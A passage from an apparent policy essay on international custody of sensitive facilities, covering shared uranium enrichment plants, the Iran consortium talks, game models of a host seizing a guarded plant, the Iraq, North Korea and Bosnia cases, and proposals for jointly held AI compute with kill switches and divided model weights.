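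A host would gain a great deal by seizing one of these plants. In 2005 Urenco's three European plants had a combined capacity of about 6 million separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment output, or an average of 2 million each. Turning natural uranium into one of the IAEA's significant quantities takes roughly 5,000 units, so an average plant could do that much work in a day. The host could not start immediately, because the centrifuges are connected to make reactor fuel, and its engineers would have to rearrange them or pass the uranium through several times. After that, it could make enough for 20 bombs in less than three weeks, while the plant in the earlier example, making 10 kg a month, needed a year. The warning time with a modern commercial plant therefore depends almost entirely on how long the rearrangement and conversion take.

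Urenco has one protection that the consultants did not plan. Since 1993 it has concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. The IAEA experts thought that a partner that lawfully left and took over its national plant could keep it running, but would find it hard to make new centrifuges. This would hamper a long program, but a host that needed only a few weeks of production could manage with the machines it had.

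Urenco also comes closest to a strategic balance. If Germany seized the plant at Gronau, the Netherlands would still have a similar one at Almelo, and Britain already has nuclear weapons. But this balance arose because each partner wanted an enrichment industry, and it covers only three allies.

Shared work also gave outsiders a chance to learn. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to start its own enrichment program. Such knowledge is more dangerous now than it was in 1946, when the plants were huge. According to the IAEA experts, the centrifuges needed to make material for one bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room.

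Under Eurodif, Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain paid for a single enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France, and each received enriched uranium in proportion to its share. France ran the plant and did not share the technology. If France had seized the plant, it would have gained little of military use, because it already had bombs and a separate military enrichment plant. The other owners would have lost their fuel and their money. By the standards of 1946, this was the most unbalanced arrangement possible, because the only plant was in the only member country with nuclear weapons.

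Italy and Iran both bought more enriched uranium from Eurodif than they could use. Iran, which had cut back its nuclear plans after the 1979 revolution, eventually got most of its investment back. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as evidence that a share in a foreign plant does not guarantee fuel.

### The 2005 report on host takeover

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, had convened the 26-country group in 2004, after several countries broke their safeguards agreements. The experts called a host country's takeover of a shared plant "breakout". They had in mind a government that expels the foreign staff, runs the plant alone, and leaves the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which bars most countries from making bombs. North Korea had recently done much the same with its own nuclear plants.

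The experts thought a shared plant gave better protection than a national one because foreign staff would be present and the partners would depend on one another's work. A takeover would anger the partners, perhaps provoke retaliation, and warn other states, "hopefully within the three months necessary to do something about it". The consultants of 1946 had hoped for a year. The experts did not explain their figure, and nothing in their report guarantees that the host would need that long.

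They suggested that hosts promise in advance to return equipment and material, accept continued inspection after leaving the NPT, or give up the right to leave it. A government willing to expel foreign engineers might well break these promises too, but having made them, it would find it harder to claim that it was acting lawfully.

The experts reversed the 1946 reasoning about where to put plants. That reasoning sought strategic balance, which required more sites, including some in new countries. The experts linked the risk of breakout to plants in countries that did not already have the technology, and they counted fewer sites as an advantage of shared plants. The change followed from the NPT, since the experts aimed to stop new countries from coming within reach of a bomb. A neighbour without a plant would have to rely on the IAEA, the Security Council and the host's partners to respond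 to a breakout.

Later proposals mostly followed the experts' approach. The Congressional Research Service (2011) lists an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Russia (another nuclear-armed host) and a German plan called the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project. Under the German plan, a host would have given the IAEA authority over a site for an enrichment plant, which was never built. Soldiers could still have entered the site, but crossing its legal boundary would have been a clearer signal than a dispute over visas.

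### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The experts also suggested that the IAEA run a fuel bank, from which a country could buy reactor fuel if its supplier cut it off for political reasons. With this backup, a country would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant. The IAEA opened the bank in 2019 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, with about $150 million from governments and a private American organisation. The agency owns the stock, about 90 tonnes of uranium enriched to just under 5 per cent. The Ulba plant stores it, and Kazakhstan is responsible for guarding it.

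If Kazakhstan seized the stock, it would have up to 4.4 tonnes of uranium-235, enough in principle for more than 100 bombs. But nobody can make a bomb from uranium at this enrichment level, and Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant. The agency has achieved roughly what the consultants wanted from denaturing, in the kind of country where the scientists of April 1946 expected denaturing to work best. A host with a hidden centrifuge plant would be much more dangerous, because more than 60% of the enrichment work is already done.

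The bank shows that governments will let an international body own nuclear material in a host country. But it is a reserve of ordinary fuel, and no country had to give up a plant to accept it.

### The proposed consortium with Iran

In 2025 negotiators considered shared ownership of uranium enrichment for Iran, which other countries suspected of wanting nuclear weapons. On 11 May Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, presented the United States with a plan for a consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. Global Village Space's *Iran offers nuclear partnership to UAE and Saudi Arabia* reported that the Gulf states would help operate Iranian plants, with enrichment capped at 3.67 per cent. Iran denied that the idea was its own and insisted that it would keep enriching uranium at home, according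 to Ynetnews' *Iran open to regional nuclear consortium, but will maintain own uranium enrichment*.

The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, responded at the end of May by proposing a different consortium. The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* reports that the United States would help Iran obtain power reactors and negotiate the construction of enrichment plants under regional management, and that Iran would have to stop all enrichment in the country as soon as it received any of these benefits. Iran International names Saudi Arabia, Oman, the Emirates, Qatar and the United States as possible members, and mentions partial relief from sanctions on Iranian oil, shipping and the central bank.

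The two sides could not agree on where the plant would stand. A senior Iranian official accepted the idea of a consortium on condition that it operated inside Iran (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). An island in the Gulf also came up as a possible site (Sinaiee, *Island vibes?*, 2025). On 4 June Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, said that halting enrichment inside the country was "out of the question".

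Both sides had reasonable objections. If the plant were in Iran, the country would already have engineers able to run it, so expelling the foreign staff would have warned other states but hardly slowed Iran down. If the plant were abroad, Iran would have had to trust its neighbours and the United States to keep supplying fuel, and its experience with Eurodif gave it little reason to. A strategic balance would have required similar plants in Iran and in one or more of the Gulf states. The reported terms did not include such plants, which would have brought several rivals closer to a bomb at once.

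Later in June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* argued that a consortium was now the best way forward for everyone. The idea was still attracting attention after September, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, although by then UN sanctions on Iran were back in force and Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that President Trump had probably decided on war before the third round of talks in Geneva ended. It also quotes an assessment that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June 2025 strikes. Little was left for a consortium to take over, and the negotiators turned to the uranium Iran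 had already enriched.

Massoud (2026), in *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme*, puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440 kg. That contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. In June 2026 the IAEA could visit only the Bushehr power station, so inspectors could not check the stock.

That spring, Iran offered to freeze enrichment for up to 15 years (Kleiman, *Iran offers uranium enrichment freeze in new three-stage framework to end war*, 2026). It also offered to send part of the stock to a third country but refused to dismantle its nuclear facilities (Bloomberg, *Iran Makes New Offer on Uranium in Response to US, WSJ Says*, 2026). A draft in late October would have had Iran either transfer or dilute the stock (The New Indian Express, *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days*, 2026).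 But the secretary of Iran's security council rules out any transfer abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

A transfer would give custody of the uranium to another state rather than an international body. The safest recipient would be a country that already had nuclear weapons, since it would gain least by keeping the material. Putting Eurodif's plant in France had the same advantage.

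On 5 November Iran sent Washington a new nuclear proposal through Qatar. An Iranian official would not describe it and told Reuters that Iran would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Qatar was still trying to restart direct talks the next day, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, Iran weigh proposals as mediation efforts intensify*. The war had strengthened the case within Iran for building a bomb. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* cites reports that a growing number of clerics and officials wanted the country to drop its pledge not to do so.

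### Which parts of the 1946 design survived

| Arrangement | Jointly or internationally owned | Siting |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | No mines or steelworks | Where the industry already was |
| Euratom | Civilian fissile material, in law | With whoever used it |
| Plutonium storage (never adopted) | Nothing; the IAEA would have supervised deposits | At existing plants |
| Urenco | Enrichment plants | In all three founding countries |
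| Eurodif | One enrichment plant | In France, which had bombs |
| Fuel bank | A stock of reactor fuel | In Kazakhstan, which has no enrichment plant |
| Iran consortium (never agreed) | One or more enrichment plants | In dispute |

Shared ownership outlasted balanced siting. Governments accepted it where it saved money or required them to give up little, and in Urenco they also kept the international staff who would raise the alarm. Balanced siting survived by accident in Urenco, and the IAEA Statute preserves only the weaker rule on dispersal. The consultants' ban on national plants disappeared, and with it their clearest danger signal, because the NPT lets its members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes.

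Balanced siting probably failed because it required governments to put dangerous plants in the countries they trusted least. Shared ownership avoided that problem because the partners were allies, or because the host countries already had nuclear weapons or could not easily turn what they held into weapons. Negotiators tried to extend shared ownership to Iran, a distrusted country, but the talks stalled over where to put the plant.

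## What do other states do when a host takes over a guarded facility?

No host has yet seized any of today's jointly owned plants or stocks, so evidence of how other governments would react has to come from elsewhere. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called a seizure "a clear signal of warlike intent" and expected other states to act on it. They would have three choices: accept the seizure, perhaps with protests and sanctions; take over the plants on their own soil; or attack the host before it had made many bombs. The host would try to predict their choice before seizing anything.

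### A response game

Suppose a host is thinking of seizing a guarded plant, and its one rival has a similar plant on its own territory. The table gives illustrative payoffs for each state. Zero is the payoff if custody continues as before, and a higher number is better for that state.

| Rival's response to a seizure | Host's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | +4 | −5 |
| Take over its own plants | −1 | −3 |
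| Attack the host | −6 | −4 |

The host's best outcome is to be the only state with bombs. If the rival responds by taking over its own plants, the host gets a short lead in an arms race, which is slightly worse for it than international custody. If the rival attacks, the result would be a disaster for the host and would also do serious harm to the rival.

After a host seizes a plant, the rival loses least by taking over its own plants. A host that expects this response will leave its plant alone, because it gets −1 if it seizes the plant and 0 if it doesn't. The rival doesn't need to make threats, because this response is already its best option.

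A rival with no plants can only accept the seizure or attack. With these payoffs, it would narrowly prefer to attack. But if the host could shell the rival's capital, the rival might lose 8 instead of 4 by attacking. It would then accept the seizure, and the host would gain 4. This is probably the best argument for the strategic balance, which gives other states a response that is less damaging than war and better than giving in.

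However, the host may doubt that the rival will respond at all. If the rival takes over its own plants with probability p and otherwise accepts the seizure, the host's expected payoff is 4(1 − p) − p, or 4 − 5p, so the host expects to gain from a seizure only if p is below 80 per cent. If the rival instead attacks with probability q and otherwise accepts, the expected payoff is 4 − 10q, so any q above 40 per cent is enough to deter the host. A takeover of the rival's own plants is a more believable response than an attack, but it has to be twice as likely to deter the host.

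### When waiting becomes dangerous

Once several countries have plants, any of them could seize the one on its territory. In a crisis, each government has to decide whether to wait or act without knowing what the others are about to do. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* describes this problem in general terms: policies that reward everyone if others cooperate "may bring disaster if they do not".

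The next table gives a state's payoff in three situations, which differ in how much a lead is worth. A state is "second" if its rival seizes first and it follows after a delay. If both wait, both get zero.

| Value of a lead | First | Second | Both at once | When a state should seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −1 | −3 | −2 | If it thinks its rival is more likely than not to seize |
| Dangerous to the slower state | −1 | −9 | −2 | If it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that its rival will seize |
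| Decisive | +2 | −9 | −2 | Always |

To get these thresholds, let r be the chance that the rival is about to seize. When a lead is worth little, waiting yields −3r on average, and seizing yields −(1 − r) − 2r, which is −1 − r. The two are equal when r is one half, so that is the threshold. When being second yields −9, waiting yields −9r on average, and the threshold falls to one eighth.

When the lead is dangerous, neither government wants bombs, and each would rather keep international custody in place than carry out a successful seizure. But if each thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the other is about to seize, both seize, and both end up worse off than if they had trusted each other. When the lead is decisive, both would seize even if neither suspected the other.

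The consultants wanted small stocks in order to lengthen the warning time. Small stocks would also have made it safer for a nervous government to wait, because a lead is most dangerous when stocks are large.

To deter a seizure abroad, a government has to be almost certain to respond by quickly taking over its own plants. It could make that response more believable by keeping trained crews near the plants and writing the orders in advance. But a neighbour that saw the crews would have good reason to think that a seizure was coming.

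### Schelling on rearmament races

In his 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that disarmament leaves states able to rearm. Deterrence therefore continues after disarmament, and depends on how fast each state can rebuild and how badly it would suffer if it rebuilt too late.

Schelling returned to the argument in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints long passages from it. Schelling pointed out that almost none of the munitions American forces used in the Second World War existed when the war began in September 1939, which slowed the United States down but did not keep it out. If neither side in a future war had nuclear weapons, he thought, the side that expected to get a few dozen megatons first would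 expect to dominate the other, whether that took days or months. Each side's nuclear facilities would become the overriding target, and either side could attack them with ordinary explosives, commandos or saboteurs.

Schelling compared such a race to the mobilisations of 1914. A country took the same steps to prepare for war as to start one, so its enemies could not tell which it was doing. The 1946 plan had the same defect, since a host that took over its plants in self-defence would look much like an aggressor.

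His 1962 remedy was "rearmament parity". He wanted any disarmament agreement to ensure that a state somewhat late in rearming would not suffer badly for it, so that governments could investigate doubtful evidence without rushing. This is close to a strategic balance with small stocks, where a lead is worth little. His argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a simple ban on nuclear weapons, which leaves each state with whatever industry it has, than to the consultants' finished plan. The objection also applies to the long transition, when only the United States would have had plants.

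Schelling later grew more pessimistic. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) predicted that a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger" plans to rebuild their arsenals and would have targets ready in one another's nuclear industries. Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, and whoever got the first few bombs would use them to coerce or disarm the others. He also allowed for calmer outcomes. Governments might make it known that they would promptly reciprocate any rearmament, as the consultants had intended, or they might agree to rearm together, up to small arsenals, under the inspectors who had been verifying their disarmament. The Authority's staff would have been well placed to supervise such an agreement if the hosts let them stay.

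Schelling had little faith in the alternative, an international force. He thought that if a major country began to rearm, few people would believe a threat from the force to use nuclear weapons against it. An invasion would mean a war, and a blockade would work only against a country that depended on imports. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), he did not expect much success in finding an ideal strategy for the force. These doubts are a serious objection to Baruch's version of the 1946 plan, which relied on collective punishment.

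Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, traces the idea of deterring rearmament with rearmament back to the 1946 report. In *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (2010), he expects states to compete over how fast they could rebuild and warns of "wildfire proliferation" once any state starts rebuilding. An enemy could stop a country's reconstitution by destroying one essential workshop, so each country would want spare facilities in several places.

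Spreading the Authority's plants over many countries would have protected the world's total capacity but not that of any one host. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) explains that Cold War strategists wanted to protect weapons for use in retaliation because they thought this made war less likely. A navy can hide missiles in a submarine, but a separation plant stays in one place, and under the 1946 plan every government would have known where it was.

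### Two critics of Schelling

The political scientist Harald Müller thinks that Schelling imagined a world without nuclear weapons but left everything else unchanged. In *Icon off the mark* (2017), Müller argues that governments that still thought a major war likely would never go down to zero, but would stop at 50, 100 or several hundred warheads. In his view, states would reach zero only through many small steps, each of which had made them feel safer, and by then they would have settled many of their disputes.

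Schelling and Müller also disagree about hidden material. Schelling wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that a responsible government would make sure it had some in reserve. Müller replies that no government would leave plutonium in a refrigerator. The government would need guards, fences and specialists who practised building bombs, and inspectors with wide rights of access would be looking for these.

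Müller is probably right about how states would reach zero, but this does not help the 1946 plan much. That plan was offered to governments that already suspected one another. It was meant to start before they trusted each other and to keep working if relations got worse.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) disputes a different assumption, that a handful of bombs can rule the world. He argues, following the writer Ward Wilson, that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union took Richmond, but the South gave up only when its armies were surrounded. Small numbers of atomic bombs are not much use against armies. Bollfrass also expects a disarmed world to have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation.

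If governments believed this, they would lose much less by being second, and they could wait. Some evidently don't believe it, since Iraq and North Korea both went to great trouble and took great risks for a few bombs.

### Iraq, 1990–91

Iraq's attempt shows what a host can do when foreigners only visit. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had highly enriched uranium in the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The Soviet Union and France had supplied the fuel, and IAEA inspectors checked it about twice a year.

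Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon afterwards began what the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* calls a "crash program" to turn its IAEA-inspected uranium fuel into a bomb. Iraqi officials later admitted to UN inspectors that they had planned around the inspection timetable. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, they meant to wait until after the IAEA's routine visit in November 1990, then divert all the uranium, enrich part of it further and turn it into metal. They planned to finish by April 1991 and present the world with a fait accompli.

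The next routine visit would have come at about the same time or a little later. The first clear sign of the seizure might therefore have been the bomb itself, leaving no warning time.

April was an ambitious date. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* says only that Iraq could have completed the project in 1991 at the earliest, and that it would have produced one or two weapons. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991. Its aircraft hit Tuwaitha, a known nuclear site, but the coalition had gone to war over Kuwait. Foreign governments learned of the crash program only in August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan.

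The case therefore doesn't show how states respond to a signal, since nobody outside Iraq received one. But it supports the consultants' preference for ownership over inspection. If an international staff had run the reactors, Iraq would have had to steal the fuel in front of them or expel them.

The bombing of Tuwaitha also shows a weakness in the option to attack. The IAEA Bulletin reported in 1992 that inspectors who arrived after the war found the Iraqis had moved the used fuel out of the site at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. Iraqi officials readily showed them where it was. Bombers can wreck a plant and stop production for years, but they can easily miss a stock that fits on a few trucks, so an attack works much better against a host that still has to produce its material.

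### North Korea, 2002–06

North Korea acted openly. In 1994 it had agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and plutonium extraction plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a less worrying type. The IAEA put seals and cameras on the equipment and kept inspectors at the site. A storage pond there held about 8,000 used fuel rods containing some 25 to 30 kg of plutonium.

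In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to having a secret enrichment program. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries the following month, and North Korea then ended the freeze.

| Date | North Korea | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | Announces that it will restart the reactor and asks the IAEA to remove its equipment | |
| 21–24 December | Breaks the seals and disables the cameras | |
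| 27–31 December | Orders the inspectors to leave; they go | |
| 6 January 2003 | | IAEA board calls on it to readmit them |
| 10 January | Announces that it is leaving the NPT | |
| 12 February | | IAEA board refers the case to the Security Council |
| Late February | Restarts the reactor | |
| 9 April | | Security Council meets and expresses concern |
| August | Joins talks with five other countries | China hosts the talks |
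| February 2005 | Declares that it has nuclear weapons | |
| 9 October 2006 | Tests one | |
| 14 October 2006 | | Security Council imposes sanctions |

The consultants had a very clear signal. North Korea announced what it would do more than a week before it touched the first seal, and foreign inspectors watched it happen. Its excuse was that it needed the reactor's electricity to replace the lost oil, but the reactor could supply very little, and few governments took the claim seriously.

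Yet other states largely accepted North Korea's takeover of Yongbyon. The IAEA's experts hoped in 2005 that the world would have about three months to respond to a breakout. Three months after the inspectors left Yongbyon, the Security Council had not yet met on the matter. The United States sent two dozen bombers to Guam in March 2003, but it was about to invade Iraq, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. South Korea strongly opposed an attack on the North. In the game's terms, an attack would have left the responders worse off than accepting the seizure.

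Japan could have started its own weapons program. It had several tonnes of separated plutonium at home, under IAEA inspection, and some of the best nuclear engineers in the world. But it did not divert the plutonium, and relied on its alliance with the United States. A state that can respond in kind may still prefer to depend on a stronger ally, and a host that knows this will put the chance of such a response well below 80 per cent.

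The delay was also far longer than the consultants had asked for. Nearly four years passed between the first broken seal and the test, which yielded less than a kiloton. But there was much less time to destroy the plutonium while its location was known. North Korea said in October 2003 that it had finished processing the rods, and when the American metallurgist Siegfried Hecker visited in January 2004, the storage pond was empty. After that, an attack on Yongbyon could have stopped further production but not recovered the plutonium North Korea already had.

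This is the closest of the three cases to the seizure of an internationally held plant, though the IAEA was only watching equipment that North Korea owned. In 2002 the United States, Russia and China all had large arsenals, so a few North Korean bombs threatened none of them with defeat. There is reason to think governments would have been more alarmed in the world the consultants wanted, because the same plutonium would have mattered much more if nobody else had bombs. Even so, the case counts heavily against the hope that governments will act because the facts are plain.

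### Bosnia, 1994–95

Other states did use force after a takeover in Bosnia, where the dispute was over ordinary heavy weapons. Bosnian Serb forces had besieged Sarajevo, the capital, since 1992. On 5 February 1994 a mortar shell killed 68 people in a market there. NATO then gave the two sides ten days to withdraw their tanks and artillery at least 20 km from the city centre or put them under UN control. The Serbs left many of their weapons at collection points on territory they held, watched by small groups of peacekeepers.

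On 5 August 1994 Bosnian Serb soldiers took a tank, two armoured personnel carriers and an anti-aircraft gun from the collection point at Ilidža, just outside Sarajevo. The UN asked NATO for help, and that evening American aircraft attacked a Serb armoured vehicle inside the exclusion zone. The Serbs gave back what they had taken.

The response took less than a day, largely because governments had finished arguing in February. They had announced a simple rule, aircraft were already patrolling, and a single strike put few of their own people at risk. A host that saw such an arrangement would have had good reason to expect a response.

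After a four-month truce ran out, the Serbs again began removing weapons from the collection points on 22 May 1995, and the shelling around Sarajevo grew worse. General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, demanded that the Serbs stop firing and return the missing weapons by noon on 25 May. They did not, and that afternoon NATO bombed an ammunition depot near Pale, the Serb headquarters. The Serbs responded by shelling several towns, and one shell killed about 70 people in Tuzla. NATO bombed the depot again the next morning.

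The Serbs then surrounded collection points and observation posts and captured well over 300 peacekeepers and military observers. They chained some of the captives to likely targets and let television crews film them. The air strikes stopped. The Serbs released the captives in groups over the next three weeks. By the time the last were free, in mid-June, the UN had given up its collection points on Serb-held land and the Serbs had recovered all the weapons stored there.

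Unlike an atomic plant, a tank needs no conversion and can be used as soon as a crew drives it off, so the response could at best punish the takeover. The Bosnian Serbs forced NATO to stop even though they were far weaker, which suggests that the peacekeepers' exposed position affected the outcome more than the balance of forces did.

### Staff as hostages

The consultants counted on the plants' international staff to raise the alarm and assumed that a host would expel them, as North Korea did. But a host that feared an attack would do better to keep the foreign engineers inside, as the Bosnian Serbs did with the peacekeepers, because an empty plant is easier to bomb. Iraq had done the same in 1990, when it held Western civilians at military and industrial sites for several months to discourage air raids. It released them in December, before the bombing began.

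Suppose hostages raise a rival's loss from attacking in the response game from 4 to 7. A rival with no plants, which would otherwise have attacked, now accepts the seizure and a loss of 5. A rival with its own plants can still take them over, for a loss of 3, without firing at anyone. The strategic balance would therefore offer some protection against hostage-taking, as long as the rival did not give way to threats against its citizens.

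The governments whose people are in danger may also differ from those that want to act. In Bosnia the United States pressed for air strikes but had no troops among the peacekeepers, while Britain and France had thousands there and were more cautious. An Authority that recruited from many countries, as the consultants wanted, would have put citizens of all those countries at risk. A host might then release engineers from hesitant countries, one group at a time, in return for their governments opposing an attack.

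In August 1995 the UN moved its most exposed soldiers out of the Serbs' reach, and NATO could act more freely because its members had fewer soldiers at risk. After another shell killed dozens of people at the Sarajevo market on 28 August, NATO began a much larger air campaign. In September the Serbs agreed to withdraw their heavy weapons from around the city.

The Authority could not easily have copied this. If it had withdrawn its staff from a plant whenever a crisis began, it would have removed the potential hostages but also the witnesses, and the host would have had the plant without seizing it. It could have reduced the problem by keeping few foreigners on each shift and sending their reports abroad automatically, but then more of the host's own people would have known how to run the plant.

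## What joint custody of AI computing power has been proposed, and would states accept it?

No international body owns a large AI data center, but since 2023 several researchers have designed bodies that would. The designs differ in where the chips would be located and who could switch them off, which affects what a host state could gain by seizing them. Any of these bodies would have to start from a very unequal distribution of computing power.

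### Who holds the chips now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, puts it at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

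*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes about 60 giant data centers, finished or under construction, only three of which are in China. Their combined capacity is about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. An international body that took over all of these sites would still leave nearly three-quarters of the world's compute in other hands.

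The American government could have handed over Oak Ridge and Hanford in 1946 because it owned them, but private companies own most AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That implies a world total of about 20 million, which would have cost $600 billion at $30,000 each, a typical price for an H100 in 2025, not counting buildings and power. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the actual cost would have been lower, but governments would still have had to buy or expropriate some of the most valuable property in the world.

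A custodian would also have trouble finding all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. The 1946 plan depended on controlling all the uranium, but a plan for compute would start with many chips already missing from the records.

### Two revivals of the 1946 monopoly

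*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its main concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work. Member states would require cloud companies to block any training run outside the facility that used more than a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total.

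The facility would stand in a neutral country. The proposal gives Singapore as an example, because it has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. A host that seized the facility would have the only one of its kind, because the ban would have closed all the others. Singapore could not defend it against a major power for long, however. Choosing a weak host therefore makes seizure by the host less of a danger, but makes it more likely that a stronger state will take the facility or pressure the host's government into handing it over.

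Hausenloy and colleagues also considered a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which they expected would make security harder. They chose not to address whether governments would agree to the ban.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) returned to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Under its "International Monopoly", one body would control the cutting edge of AI, probably through the supply of advanced chips. The paper's main argument for this was close to the consultants' argument against inspection. If only the international body has large data centers, nobody has to check whether each training run in a state's own data centers is permitted.

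They suggested two safeguards. Training runs might require digital keys held by several major powers, so that no power could start one without the others' consent. The body could also put its data centers where any major power could threaten them with conventional weapons. They pointed out that a similar vulnerability already exists by accident, since Taiwan makes a very large share of the world's advanced chips and is within reach of the leading powers.

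Emery-Xu and colleagues thought the most feasible multilateral option was a non-proliferation agreement, which would keep the technology within a club of leading states. They did not recommend the monopoly over other arrangements. They found no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. States would also want to know what position they would be in if an agreement collapsed, a concern that strategic balance was meant to address in 1946.

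### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought published a much more concrete design in January 2026, though it is a work in progress and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The design is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, with votes weighted by investment and a large American share. "Intelsat for AGI" would be a similar organisation that builds AGI, here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and eventually superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.

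Nine countries would be founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan is excluded because its presence might keep China away. China could join later and buy a stake.

Members would stop training the most advanced systems on their own. The proposal's draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit suggested for MAGIC, and anyone exceeding it would need the organisation's approval. The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to train these systems, and would own the results. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage.

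Under the 1946 plan, a host would have had to expel the Authority's international staff to take control of a facility. Forethought's design exercises custody through a contractor and does not require foreign staff in the data centers. If an American company ran a site in Texas with American employees, the US government could take control of it without expelling anyone. Other members would need their own people in the building, or a reliable way to monitor it from abroad, to get the warning that an expulsion would have given.

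Half of the project's compute would be in the United States, partly because electricity is cheaper there than in most of the other founding countries and because the US government would be unlikely to join otherwise. The other half would go to the remaining founders, but the proposal doesn't specify their shares. The draft treaty would even allow a single country to host all of it.

The founders' kill switches are explicitly meant to guard against a seizure by one member, the United States. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed.

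If the encryption worked and the United States had not copied the weights while the system was running, a seizure would leave it with chips and only one part of the weights. Six of the other eight founders could still reassemble the system and run it on their own half of the compute. This would improve on 1946, when the seizing state's rivals would at best have had the same equipment as it did. But American companies would probably have done most of the development, and their engineers would know how to train a replacement.

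The draft treaty includes the fifty-fifty division of compute but not the kill switches or the divided weights. Those two measures are the other members' main protection, so those members would be foolish to leave them to a later technical agreement.

### Votes and kill switches

The United States would own 52 per cent of the organisation. The other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them, and 10 per cent would go to all countries that kept the rules, including those outside the organisation. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes.

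A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a system or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States might meet the first requirement alone. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 of those 77, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. It would then need only five other founders to agree.

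The draft treaty classes enforcement as a major decision, which requires a two-thirds majority. The other members could not reach two-thirds without the United States, so they could never vote to punish an American seizure. Baruch insisted in 1946 that no state should be able to veto its own punishment, but this design would give the largest host that veto. The kill switches would therefore have to work without a vote of the whole organisation.

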